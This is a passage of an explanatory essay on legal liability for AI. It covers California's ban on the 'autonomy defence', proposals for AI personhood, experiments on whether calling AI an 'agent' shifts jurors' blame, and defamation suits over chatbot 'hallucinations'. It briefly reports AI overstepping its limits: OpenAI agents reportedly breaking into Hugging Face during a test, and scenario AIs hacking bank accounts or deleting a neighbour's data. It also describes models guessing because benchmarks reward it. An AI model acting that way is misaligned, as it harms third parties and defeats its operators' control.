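The August ruling also has a drawback for users. If they are the ones accessing Amazon, they are also the ones breaking its terms. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against them. Amazon is unlikely to sue its own customers over a few purchases, but it could close their accounts.

### California bars the autonomy defence

Defendants in California can no longer use Air Canada's argument in cases involving AI. Assembly Bill 316, which Assemblymember Maggy Krell introduced, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, the defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

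The Assembly approved the final text by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the technology group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce among the bill's opponents. Labour unions supported the bill.

The law still allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted" and says some developers had tried to use the defence it removes.

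Suppose a warehouse company uses an AI program to schedule its robots, and the program sends one through a door marked for staff, where it breaks a worker's foot. The company can argue that it tested the program on 9,000 routes, that none went through that door, and that no reasonable company would have expected this one to. It can't defend itself by saying that the program chose the route on its own. Both arguments rely on much of the same evidence, but the first is about what the company did and knew.

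California law already made people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, so the autonomy defence probably had poor prospects before 2026. The new law may mainly help courts dismiss the argument quickly. It also discourages companies from using the argument to frighten people out of suing.

The law's definition of AI, which is close to the EU's, requires a system to "infer" how to generate outputs, so a scheduling program with fixed rules might fall outside it. This matters little, because a judge is unlikely to accept that such a program had acted on its own.

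Foreseeability is also central to California's own lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026. OpenAI's software agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Because this claim concerns the company's own precautions, a court doesn't have to decide whether the software agents had intentions or were legal agents.

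### Proposals to make AI a legal person, and laws against it

A program could be responsible for its own actions only if the law made it a person, as it does with companies. In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons". The robots would then be responsible for making good any damage they caused.

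Electronic personhood was less strange than it sounds. A company has no mind either, but people can sue it because it owns property. Parliament listed personhood alongside compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Either of these could have given a robot's victims something to claim against, without making the robot a person. Personhood alone would give victims a defendant with no assets, and might protect the manufacturer.

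More than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics opposed the proposal in an open letter in 2018, and the Commission did not take it up. Parliament changed course in October 2020, stating in a resolution on AI liability that there was no need to give AI systems legal personality. The EU's later product liability directive makes manufacturers liable for software instead.

Some American states have ruled out personhood for AI in advance. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. Utah passed a similar law in 2024. A 2025 Ohio bill would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property or running companies.

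These laws have had little effect so far, since the courts in *Moffatt* and the Perplexity case had no such statute and still refused to treat software as a person. They would matter if a legislature or a judge later wanted to try a limited form of personhood, for example to let a trading program hold its own insured account. They don't stop anyone from calling software an "agent" or determine which of the people behind a program is liable.

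### Whether "agent" reduces or widens a company's responsibility

Critics of the word "agent" argue that it helps companies distance themselves from what their products do. "Our agent made a mistake" sounds as if a colleague erred, and is less of an admission than "our software is defective". Describing a product as autonomous can also help a company argue later that nobody could have predicted what it would do. At least one company, Air Canada, tried a similar defence in a legal dispute, and California's legislators took the risk of such defences seriously enough to pass a law.

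The opposite argument is that "agent" widens responsibility. A principal is often liable for an agent's mistakes even when the principal was not careless, so a company that insists its chatbot is its agent risks being held to a stricter rule than negligence. Calling a program an agent may also lead customers to expect loyalty from it. A shopping agent that favours products from companies that pay its developer looks worse than a search engine that does the same.

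The rulings give more support to the second argument, but only for agents in the legal sense. Workday may be liable because Congress wrote "any agent" into the discrimination laws. If the statutes covered only "employers", Mobley would have needed another theory. The word widens liability here, but it refers to a company and was in the statutes long before anyone sold AI agents. No court in these cases held anyone liable, or excused anyone, because a program was an "agent" in the computing sense.

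Of the two labels, only "tool" has helped a company. It helped Perplexity because responsibility for a tool usually falls on whoever uses it, and the court decided that the user was the shopper. The same reasoning hurt Air Canada, which was using the chatbot to answer customers. Workday also wanted to be treated as a supplier of tools, but failed because its customers had allegedly handed over the decision as well as the paperwork. Replacing "agent" with "tool", as some critics want companies to do, could therefore make it easier for a developer to blame its users.

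Opposing lawyers can still use a vendor's marketing as evidence against it, even if the judge ignores the term "autonomous agent". Lin cited Workday's claims about automatic hiring decisions as a reason to believe that its software made them, and Amazon used Perplexity's marketing to contradict Perplexity's denial that Comet was agentic. Such language may also influence how jurors assign blame.

A single program can be a tool under one law and make its vendor an agent under another. Suppose a recruiter installs an AI browser assistant and tells it to log in to a jobs website, read 87 applications and reject all but ten. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the recruiter accesses the website and the assistant is a tool. Under Lin's reasoning, the assistant's developer may be the employer's agent, because the employer has handed over the decision about whom to reject. Both answers can be right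 because the CFAA question depends on who entered a computer, while the Title VII question depends on who did the employer's job.

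## Experiments on "agent" and "tool" descriptions and who gets the blame

People with legal training made the rulings on Air Canada, Workday and Perplexity. In many American injury cases, though, a jury determines who pays by assigning percentages of fault. If jurors hear a lawyer describe a program as an autonomous agent, they might blame the program and let the company behind it pay less.

Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, borrow the term "agency laundering" to describe companies deliberately shifting blame to an algorithm. In the research they review, people typically blame a human more than an AI system for the same action, but still put some blame on the AI. It is harder to tell whether the word "agent" adds to that blame, because most experiments changed much more than a single word.

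### An AI artist and the people around it

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with a machine learning program, for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. Christie's advertised the picture as "not the product of a human mind", but Obvious, a Paris art collective, had selected, printed and marketed it. Obvious received all the money, though it had apparently used lightly adapted code that the 19-year-old artist Robbie Barrat had put online.

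Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, based their experiments on a similar story. A crowd makes the pictures the program learns from, a technologist creates the learning algorithm, an artist uses it to train the program, and a curator picks a picture and takes it to auction. In the second study, about 320 people read one of two descriptions of the AI. One presented it as a tool the artist used, and the other as an artist in its own right, with human-like traits. The picture either sold at a prestigious auction or led to a fine for violating copyright law. Participants rated everyone's responsibility, including the AI's, and divided the $400,000 award or fine among the humans.

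| | Responsibility under the agent description | Share of the $400,000 under the agent description |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Higher | Not eligible |
| Technologist | Higher | Higher |
| Artist | Lower | Lower |
| Curator | No clear change | No clear change |
| Crowd | No clear change | No clear change |

Judging by the reported test statistics, responsibility shifted by about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and the amounts of money shifted somewhat more. Awards and fines moved in the same direction.

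This complicates the claim that agent language shields developers. The technologist, the closest thing to a developer in the story, got more of the responsibility and more of the fine when the AI was described as an "agent". The artist using the program benefited from that description, at least when there was a fine to pay. Perhaps people credit the results to the user when they see the AI as a tool, and to its builder when they see the AI as doing the work itself. If so, a developer who wants to avoid blame should prefer the word "tool", as Perplexity did in court.

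The comparison with today's companies is loose, though, because the artist in the story also trained the program, whereas a company such as OpenAI trains its own. Participants held the artist most responsible overall, ahead of the curator and the technologist.

The experiment also can't show the effect of the word "agent" on its own. The agent version changed both how the AI behaved and the language used to describe it, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two. Someone who reads that a program made its own decisions has learned something about who did the work, so it is reasonable for them to give the artist less credit.

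The result also differs from what one would expect from Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which a person close to a failure absorbs the outrage, however little control they had, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Epstein and colleagues give the example of a traveller who shouts at an airline desk clerk about a cancelled flight. In their experiment, though, the agent description moved responsibility away from the person working with the machine and towards someone further removed from it.

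### Changing the grammar or adding a personality

Later experiments changed less of the description. Psychologists already knew that grammar can affect how much people blame each other. Readers blamed a woman more for a fire, and assigned her more of its cost, when told that she "toppled the candle" than when told that "the candle toppled". *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) tested whether something similar happens with AI.

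The 122 participants, mostly first- and second-year university students, read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people went to hospital and one died. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." Participants then rated responsibility from 1 to 100.

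The average responsibility ratings hardly differed between the two versions. The AI got 50 in the agent version and 49 in the instrument version, and the company got 72 and 69. If anything, participants held the company slightly more responsible when the AI was described as the agent. Petersen and Almor nevertheless conclude that agent language makes people hold companies less responsible, because a regression that accounted for participants' experience with AI found such an effect.

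That conclusion is hard to rely on. The regression lets the effect of the wording vary with experience, so its main figure for the wording may differ from the average gap between the two groups. Petersen and Almor prefer the regression because many ratings clustered at 0, 50 or 100, which makes averages less informative. But the median ratings for the company, 72 and 71, were almost identical too.

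The two versions differ in more than grammar. Dr. A.I. relies on "what it knew" in one and on "the company's data" in the other, and only the agent version calls the recommendation an error.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, changed the description much more by giving the AI a personality. In one experiment, some of the 163 participants read about an AI system called "Tay", described as a tall 30-year-old man who enjoys hiking and has a dog. The others read about the same system without the personal details. In one of the stories, the system puts high-status people first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the AI's fault at 3.03 with the personality and 2.36 without it. The company's rating did not fall, at 6.04 with the personality and 5.63 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

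In another experiment, Joo asked 101 people to divide 100% of the responsibility for a case in which an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old. This time the personality raised the AI's share from 5.8% to 10.2% and lowered the company's from 29.5% to 23.2%. Both changes only just reached statistical significance, in tests that looked for an effect in one direction.

The scoring method may explain much of the difference between these results. People using separate scales can blame the AI without blaming anyone else less, but when the shares must add up to 100%, giving the AI more blame means giving someone else less. Jurors also assign percentages that must add up to 100, so Joo's second method is closer to what they do. However, a real verdict form has no line for the AI, because it cannot be a defendant.

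### Machines, tools and companions

Jurors will also have heard companies and journalists describe AI long before any trial. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) tested how such descriptions affect how people see language models. In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes. The "machine" video explained how a model predicts the next word, the "tool" video showed everyday uses, and the "companion" video presented models as possible social partners.

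Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. The machine and tool videos made no clear difference to these beliefs. But the tool group trusted models' answers more than the companion group did, with averages of 4.77 and 4.31.

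In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to 604 new participants and again found that the companion video raised ratings of mental capacities. Participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time whichever video they had watched, except when Theta contradicted itself. In those cases, people who had seen the machine video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants.

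Neither experiment measured blame. Joo's results suggest that people who see more of a mind in an AI system will also blame it more, so the companion video might have made viewers more likely to blame AI. But that is uncertain, because in the second experiment a description that changed people's beliefs about AI hardly changed what they did with its answers.

People who call a system a "tool" may still blame it. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, an experiment on AI assistants that give advice by voice or by vibration, participants assigned some of the responsibility to the assistant, even though most of them described it as a tool when asked afterwards.

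### Who chose the goal and the means

"Agent" may affect blame mainly by making people guess that a program chose its own actions. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants directly what the program had chosen. About 160 people read that an AI system had hacked hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. In one version Brown told it to hack the bank. In another he only asked it to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided on hacking. In the third he mentioned that he needed money for a political campaign, and the AI chose both the goal and the means. Participants rated Brown and the AI from 0 to 100:

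| Who chose what | Causal role, user | Causal role, AI | Blame, user | Blame, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

All three versions call the system "a powerful, multipurpose AI", so the large differences between their results come from the facts of the story. The blame assigned to the user fell by 37 points when the AI chose the means, while no average in Petersen and Almor's experiment moved by more than 3 points when the grammar changed. A juror who has seen the program's instructions and activity logs therefore has much better evidence about blame than the word "agent" provides.

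Participants still gave the developer a large causal role when the AI acted autonomously. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had either ignored security tests showing that the AI could attack banks or never carried out such tests. Participants rated the developer's causal role at around 80 in both versions. Adding the developer hardly changed the ratings for the AI but lowered those for the user, most clearly where the AI had chosen the means. That version also mentioned that the user had left the AI unsupervised, which should have counted against him. However, the developer's failings were obvious in both versions, and a real developer would dispute them.

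How a story names the parts of an AI system may matter more than what it calls the whole system. Carro and Lagnado also described the AI system as two components, a large language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the AI chose the means, participants gave the user a causal rating of 25, compared with 51 when the story treated the AI as one system, although the user made the same request in both cases. Participants apparently divided responsibility among the parts the story named. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the two groups took part in separate experiments.

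### Blame leakage

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the AI's share of the blame when the law does not allow it to have one. Their November 2026 experiment is the closest of these studies to a jury's task. They taught 199 Americans a simplified version of the legal test for negligence, then asked each to judge two of four stories, giving 398 records. In one story, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deletes a neighbour's business data from the server they share. The victim loses $100,000 in every story.

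Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that had developed and deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Of the 190 people who passed a reading check on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted data and gave the company no separate blame "since it wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

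Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. "Blame leakage" is their term for cases in which some of the AI's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. They measured it in two ways, which are easiest to see with the answers that one participant gave about a leaked manuscript:

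| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company took the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If every share grew in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The absolute measure compares the second answer with what it would be if the company had taken the AI's whole share. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 records that blamed the AI, or 73%. The proportional measure assumes that removing the AI should leave the other shares in the same ratio. If the AI had a share of $a$ percent and somebody else had $s$ percent, that person's new share would be

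$$\frac{100\,s}{100-a}$$

By this measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 records, or 27%. (The formula does not work for the other two, which gave the AI all the fault.)

The range from 27% to 73% reflects a legal disagreement more than uncertainty about what participants did. Anyone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as it does for an employee will prefer the absolute measure. The proportional measure follows the way American law usually redistributes the share of a party that cannot pay. Both percentages exclude the records in which the AI received no blame, about three quarters of the total. Across all records that passed the check, blame leaked in roughly 18% by the absolute measure and 7% by the proportional one.

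The experiment varied the AI's legal status but used the same descriptions of a "generative AI system" throughout, so the results can't show whether calling it an "agent" would have increased the blame or the leakage. Nguyen and colleagues found that people who saw more of a mind in AI were hardly more likely to blame it, with correlations of about 0.1. That is some evidence against a large effect of human-like language. But participants answered the questions about minds for AI systems they used in daily life, and they may have thought differently about the ones in the stories.

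The experiment also had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without new information in between, so some of the leakage may just be participants changing their minds.

### What five percentage points can cost

In some states, a victim can lose all her compensation if even a small share of the AI's fault shifts to her. For example, a shop owner loses $100,000 when her neighbour's AI program deletes her data. A juror at first assigns 50% of the fault to the company behind the program, 30% to the neighbour, 20% to the AI and none to the shop owner. The judge then explains that the AI can't bear fault.

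Most American states use some form of comparative negligence, which reduces a victim's compensation by her share of the fault. A few, including Maryland, still apply contributory negligence, under which a victim with any share of the fault gets nothing. If the company and the neighbour can both pay, she recovers:

| What happens to the AI's 20% | Victim | Company | User | Comparative negligence | Contributory negligence |
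|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes all of it | 0% | 70% | 30% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| The other shares grow in proportion | 0% | 62.5% | 37.5% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 5 points go to the victim, 10 to the company and 5 to the user | 5% | 60% | 35% | $95,000 | $0 |

If the shares of fault all grow in proportion, a victim who started with none still has none, so her 5% is leakage by both measures.

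When blame leaks to a user who cannot pay, the victim can also lose money. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the shop owner would collect $70,000 from the company in the first row of the table but only $60,000 in the last. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full $95,000 from the company. Nguyen and colleagues propose this rule for companies and users that were careless with generative AI. It would not protect her from contributory negligence, and it would not help when blame leaks only to the victim, as it did in 23 of their records.

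Jurors who knew about these rules could avoid the result by keeping her share at zero, but few participants did anything like this. In the last part of the experiment, Nguyen and colleagues explained rules with sharp cut-offs to some participants and showed them how their percentages translated into money. Only 10 of 258 records crossed a cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned about one. One participant who had just learned about contributory negligence lowered an author's share from 20% to zero, explaining that the author could not have foreseen what his editor would do.

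### From written scenarios to real juries

Real juries may pay more attention to cut-offs than these participants did. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Best and Donohue on states where victims get nothing if they bear most of the fault. Juries there were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault than juries in states without that cut-off. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the states could explain it, but it uses actual verdicts.

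Juries in states with contributory negligence also usually give a yes-or-no answer on whether the victim's carelessness contributed to the harm. A juror who would have assigned the victim 5% of the fault might answer no.

Another difference is that participants, unlike real jurors, could assign fault to the AI. They saw it in a list of parties and had to put a number beside it, which may have suggested that blaming it was reasonable. No group divided the fault without that option. Jurors might still blame the program privately, but nobody knows how often, or whether they would then give its share to the company.

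Wording effects are probably the least likely to survive a trial, because jurors hear both sides. If the company's lawyer calls the program an autonomous agent, the victim's lawyer can call it a defective product and show the jury the design documents. Jurors then discuss the case, and one may object that a program can't be at fault. But discussion could also spread a mistaken view, so it won't necessarily make the verdict fairer.

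The participants were not typical jurors either. Petersen and Almor recruited students. Nguyen and colleagues accepted only people with a university degree. Their survey began with a demanding test of the legal concepts, and 94 people gave up before finishing the survey. Real jurors may understand their instructions less well, and more of them may continue to blame the program.

This matters for laws such as California's, which stops defendants from arguing that AI autonomously caused the harm. Jurors can still think so, and the law does not tell them to add the program's share of the blame to the company's. Courts already do this with employees, as in *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), where a Pennsylvania court added an employee's 19% of the fault to the employer's 45%. If judges could tell jurors to treat a program's mistakes the same way, the victim and the user would bear none of the program's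 share. Since American law generally treats programs as tools, not legal agents, a legislature would probably have to authorise such an instruction.

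## "Hallucination", "confabulation" or "error"

When a chatbot presents something false as fact, most people say that it "hallucinated". Critics think this word makes a product's fault sound like an illness and its maker seem less responsible. Courts and regulators have dealt with false outputs in defamation suits, data protection complaints and more than 2,000 cases of invented legal citations, so there is some evidence on whether the word affects who is liable.

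### From a useful trick to a failure

"Hallucination" wasn't always a criticism. In 2000 the computer vision researchers Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used the word for a program that sharpened small, blurred pictures of faces. The program was meant to add plausible detail that the original picture did not contain.

Researchers working on language later used "hallucination" to mean a fault. As Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) recount in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, early papers in that field applied the word to text that was unfaithful to a source document. If a program summarised an article about a mayor and added the mayor's party, which the article had not mentioned, the summary contained a hallucination even if the party was correct.

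The earlier meaning of "hallucination", output that a source document doesn't support, was too narrow for chatbots, because people often ask them questions without supplying one. Researchers began to use the word for statements that conflict with the facts, and some also use it for contradictions and ignored instructions. The share of papers that define the word has fallen steadily since 2021.

This can mislead buyers. Suppose a vendor advertises a legal research tool as "hallucination-free" because every answer links to a real court decision. The tool can still describe the decision wrongly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which legal tools that look up documents before answering hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

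### Objections to the word and its rivals

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, such as a voice in an empty room. A language model that gives the wrong date of birth has not misperceived anything. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) keep the word but concede that the failure "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience".

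Technical metaphors rarely fit exactly, and nobody expects a computer virus to cause a fever. "Hallucination" is more misleading because it suggests an occasional disturbance in a mind that otherwise sees the world correctly, whereas a language model produces its true and false statements in the same way.

Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo objected in 2023, in a journal on schizophrenia, that the word "hallucination" also stigmatises people who have real hallucinations. Any harm the AI usage adds would be hard to measure, but avoiding the word has little downside where a plain alternative is available.

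The US standards agency NIST chose "confabulation" for its 2024 profile of generative AI risks. In neuropsychology, patients confabulate when they fill gaps in their memory with false stories without intending to deceive anyone. This is closer than hallucination to what a chatbot does when it lacks a fact and produces a fluent answer anyway. But "confabulation" is also a clinical term, often for a symptom of brain damage, so the objection about stigma still applies. Fewer people know the word, which may limit the harm but makes it less useful in a warning.

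The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed the term "bullshit" in 2024. They follow Harry Frankfurt, who defined a bullshitter as someone who doesn't care whether what they say is true, unlike a liar, who cares enough to hide the truth. The word correctly implies that a chatbot's true statements deserve suspicion too. It is less clear that models are indifferent to truth, since Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity partly predicts whether its answer is accurate. Judges are also unlikely to adopt the term.

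Kim and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication". The word can mean only that something is made up, but "fabricated evidence" implies that somebody meant to deceive. That could matter in American defamation law, where a defendant's fabrication of a story can be evidence that the defendant knew it was false. Calling a chatbot's output "fabricated" doesn't prove that anyone at the company knew about it.

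"Error" avoids all these problems but is too broad, since it covers both a misspelt name and a confident accusation of murder against an innocent man. The word also doesn't indicate why the output sounds so plausible.

### Why language models guess

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, treat hallucinations as ordinary statistical errors that developers' tests then reward.

A language model first learns from a large body of text. False statements in that text are an obvious source of false answers, but Kalai and colleagues prove that models would make errors even if all of the text were true. They compare writing a valid statement with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible but wrong ones. Half the statements in the judging test come from the training text, and half are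 wrong ones chosen at random. The model "accepts" a statement if its probability of writing that statement is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Then

$$\text{err} \geq 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes something wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the judging test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The last term, $\delta$, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and is usually small at this stage.

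The factor of 2 arises because only half the statements in the test are wrong. If the model accepts a tenth of all wrong statements, it writes each of those with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they make up more than a tenth of what it writes, but accepting them adds only five percentage points to its error rate on the test.

Birthdays show why the model can't always do well on the test. No pattern connects people's names with their birthdays, so a model can't work out a date it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

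This proof doesn't make hallucinations inevitable, because a model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates. Developers also train models further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues think that hallucinations survive this training because most tests of AI models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability $p$ of guessing correctly earns $p$ points on average by guessing, so guessing never lowers its expected score. If a wrong answer cost $c$ points instead, guessing would pay only when

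$$p-(1-p)c>0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests, because adding a few special tests for hallucination would leave all the others rewarding guesses.

In a lawsuit, a claimant could use this paper to argue that developers knew by September 2025 how their own grading encouraged false answers. A developer could use it to respond that some errors follow from the statistics of language, so a false answer doesn't prove carelessness.

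### A narrower meaning for "confabulation"

Kim and colleagues accept "hallucination" as a general term but want to limit it to wrong answers that a model gives confidently. They call such a mistake a "semantic illusion" if the model can answer correctly when somebody rephrases the question or changes the settings without giving it new information, and a "confabulation" if the model never answers correctly and never expresses doubt.

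The term "semantic illusion" comes from research on people. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know that it was Noah's ark. They fail to use knowledge they have, whereas a confabulating model probably lacks the knowledge or can't retrieve it.

The distinction has practical value because the two failures need different remedies. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, and found that the reduction methods worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. The detection methods flagged hedged answers more often than confident mistakes, although readers can see the hedging for themselves.

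Few researchers make these distinctions. Of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 lead authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work did so.

The test for confabulation doesn't exclude lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question will almost certainly be right at least once in ten rephrasings, so its ignorance would look like a semantic illusion. If the question asked for a birthday, this would happen less than 3% of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the label depends on which rephrasings researchers try, and that more rephrasings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse.

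NIST and Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for different sets of mistakes. NIST's definition covers confident falsehoods in general, while Kim and colleagues' excludes those that rephrasing the question fixes. Suppose a hospital's contract limits a chatbot's "confabulation rate" to 5%, and the chatbot gives confident wrong answers to 11% of questions, falling to 4% after rephrasing. The vendor has broken the contract under NIST's definition but not under Kim and colleagues'. The hospital should define the term in the contract or just write "wrong answers".

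### *Walters v. OpenAI*: warnings, disbelief and fault

Defamation is a good test of whether the word matters in law, because the complaint is about a false statement. In the United States, the claimant generally must show that the defendant communicated a damaging false statement of fact to someone else and was at least negligent. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

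In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT accurately summarised the parts of the complaint he pasted in. He then gave it a link to the whole document. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open links, but after he tried twice more, it produced a summary in which the foundation accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. ChatGPT had invented the accusation, and Riehl knew this within 90 minutes.

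Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. *AI one year on* (Tedone, 2026) counts three independent reasons for the ruling.

Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as "actual facts", and Riehl himself didn't believe the accusation. OpenAI had warned him repeatedly that ChatGPT could be wrong, and he knew from experience that its answers were sometimes made up. ChatGPT's output had also included warnings that it couldn't read the document and that its knowledge cutoff was September 2021, long before the lawsuit.

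Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, since no amount of care would protect a developer. Walters had no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, according to the extracts in Goldman (2025), *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. He also couldn't prove actual malice, because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false.

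Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage. Goldman thinks the case was so weak that other courts can learn little from it, but warns that no one will be able to win such a claim if disclaimers are enough to defeat it.

Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, credits its victory partly to the company's warnings and its efforts to reduce hallucinations. But OpenAI could warn users without the word "hallucination". *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, quotes the company's terms of service, which state that output "may not always be accurate". Cason's reasoning would work equally well if everyone in the case had said "error".

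The role of Riehl's experience is more worrying for claimants. Tedone points out that people may rely on AI more as it becomes more accurate, which might make a judge less willing to assume that readers doubt it.

### Suits against Google

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. His suit lists 22 statements by Google's AI tools, including false claims that he had raped a minor and shot a man in the leg. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that a Google spokesman said the issues mostly concerned "hallucinations in Bard [Google's earlier chatbot] that we addressed in 2023". According to Mind Matters (2025), an opinion site hostile to Google's argument, the company's motion to dismiss also relied on "the well-known evidence of LLM hallucination".

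Google used the word "hallucination" as part of its defence in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The defence has not worked so far, and Judge Adams in Delaware refused to dismiss the case in July (Adams, 2026).

Adams held that *Walters* didn't help Google, because Cason had ruled after the parties exchanged evidence. The Delaware court did not yet know which disclaimers Google had shown to whom. Delaware law also doesn't require a claimant to prove that a reader believed the statement. Starbuck says two people approached him about the claims, one asking whether the assault allegations were true and the other apparently convinced that he had joined the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol.

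Starbuck also has a better argument about fault than Walters did. He says he wrote to Google's lawyers on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. Those letters could show that Google knew what its chatbot was inventing about him, not just that it sometimes invents things. But nobody has yet established what the letters contained, and Adams only had to decide whether Starbuck's claim was possible.

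The suit relies partly on the chatbot's statements about itself. Google's AI allegedly "admitted" that it had given false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. Adams accepted for now that this might be true. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, more plausibly calls such admissions "red herrings", since a chatbot that invents criminal records can also invent user statistics. The word "admitted" makes the chatbot's output sound like testimony from somebody at Google.

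Other suits have not produced a clearer answer. Starbuck dropped an earlier case against Meta, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes Wolf River Electric's suit against Google, in which the parties were still arguing over whether the case belonged in state or federal court.

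### A German court rejects the warning defence

A Munich court gave much less weight to what users know about AI. Two related publishers complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. They said that when someone searched for their name with the German word for "scam" in January 2026, the overview answered yes and described subscription traps and unfair bills. The AI had confused them with dubious firms, and none of the linked sources made that connection, according to *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

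On 28 May 2026 the court ordered Google to stop repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). It treated the overviews as Google's own content, so Google could not use the legal protections for companies that only host or link to what others write. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) writes that the falsehood was ordinary but the court's theory of liability was unusual.

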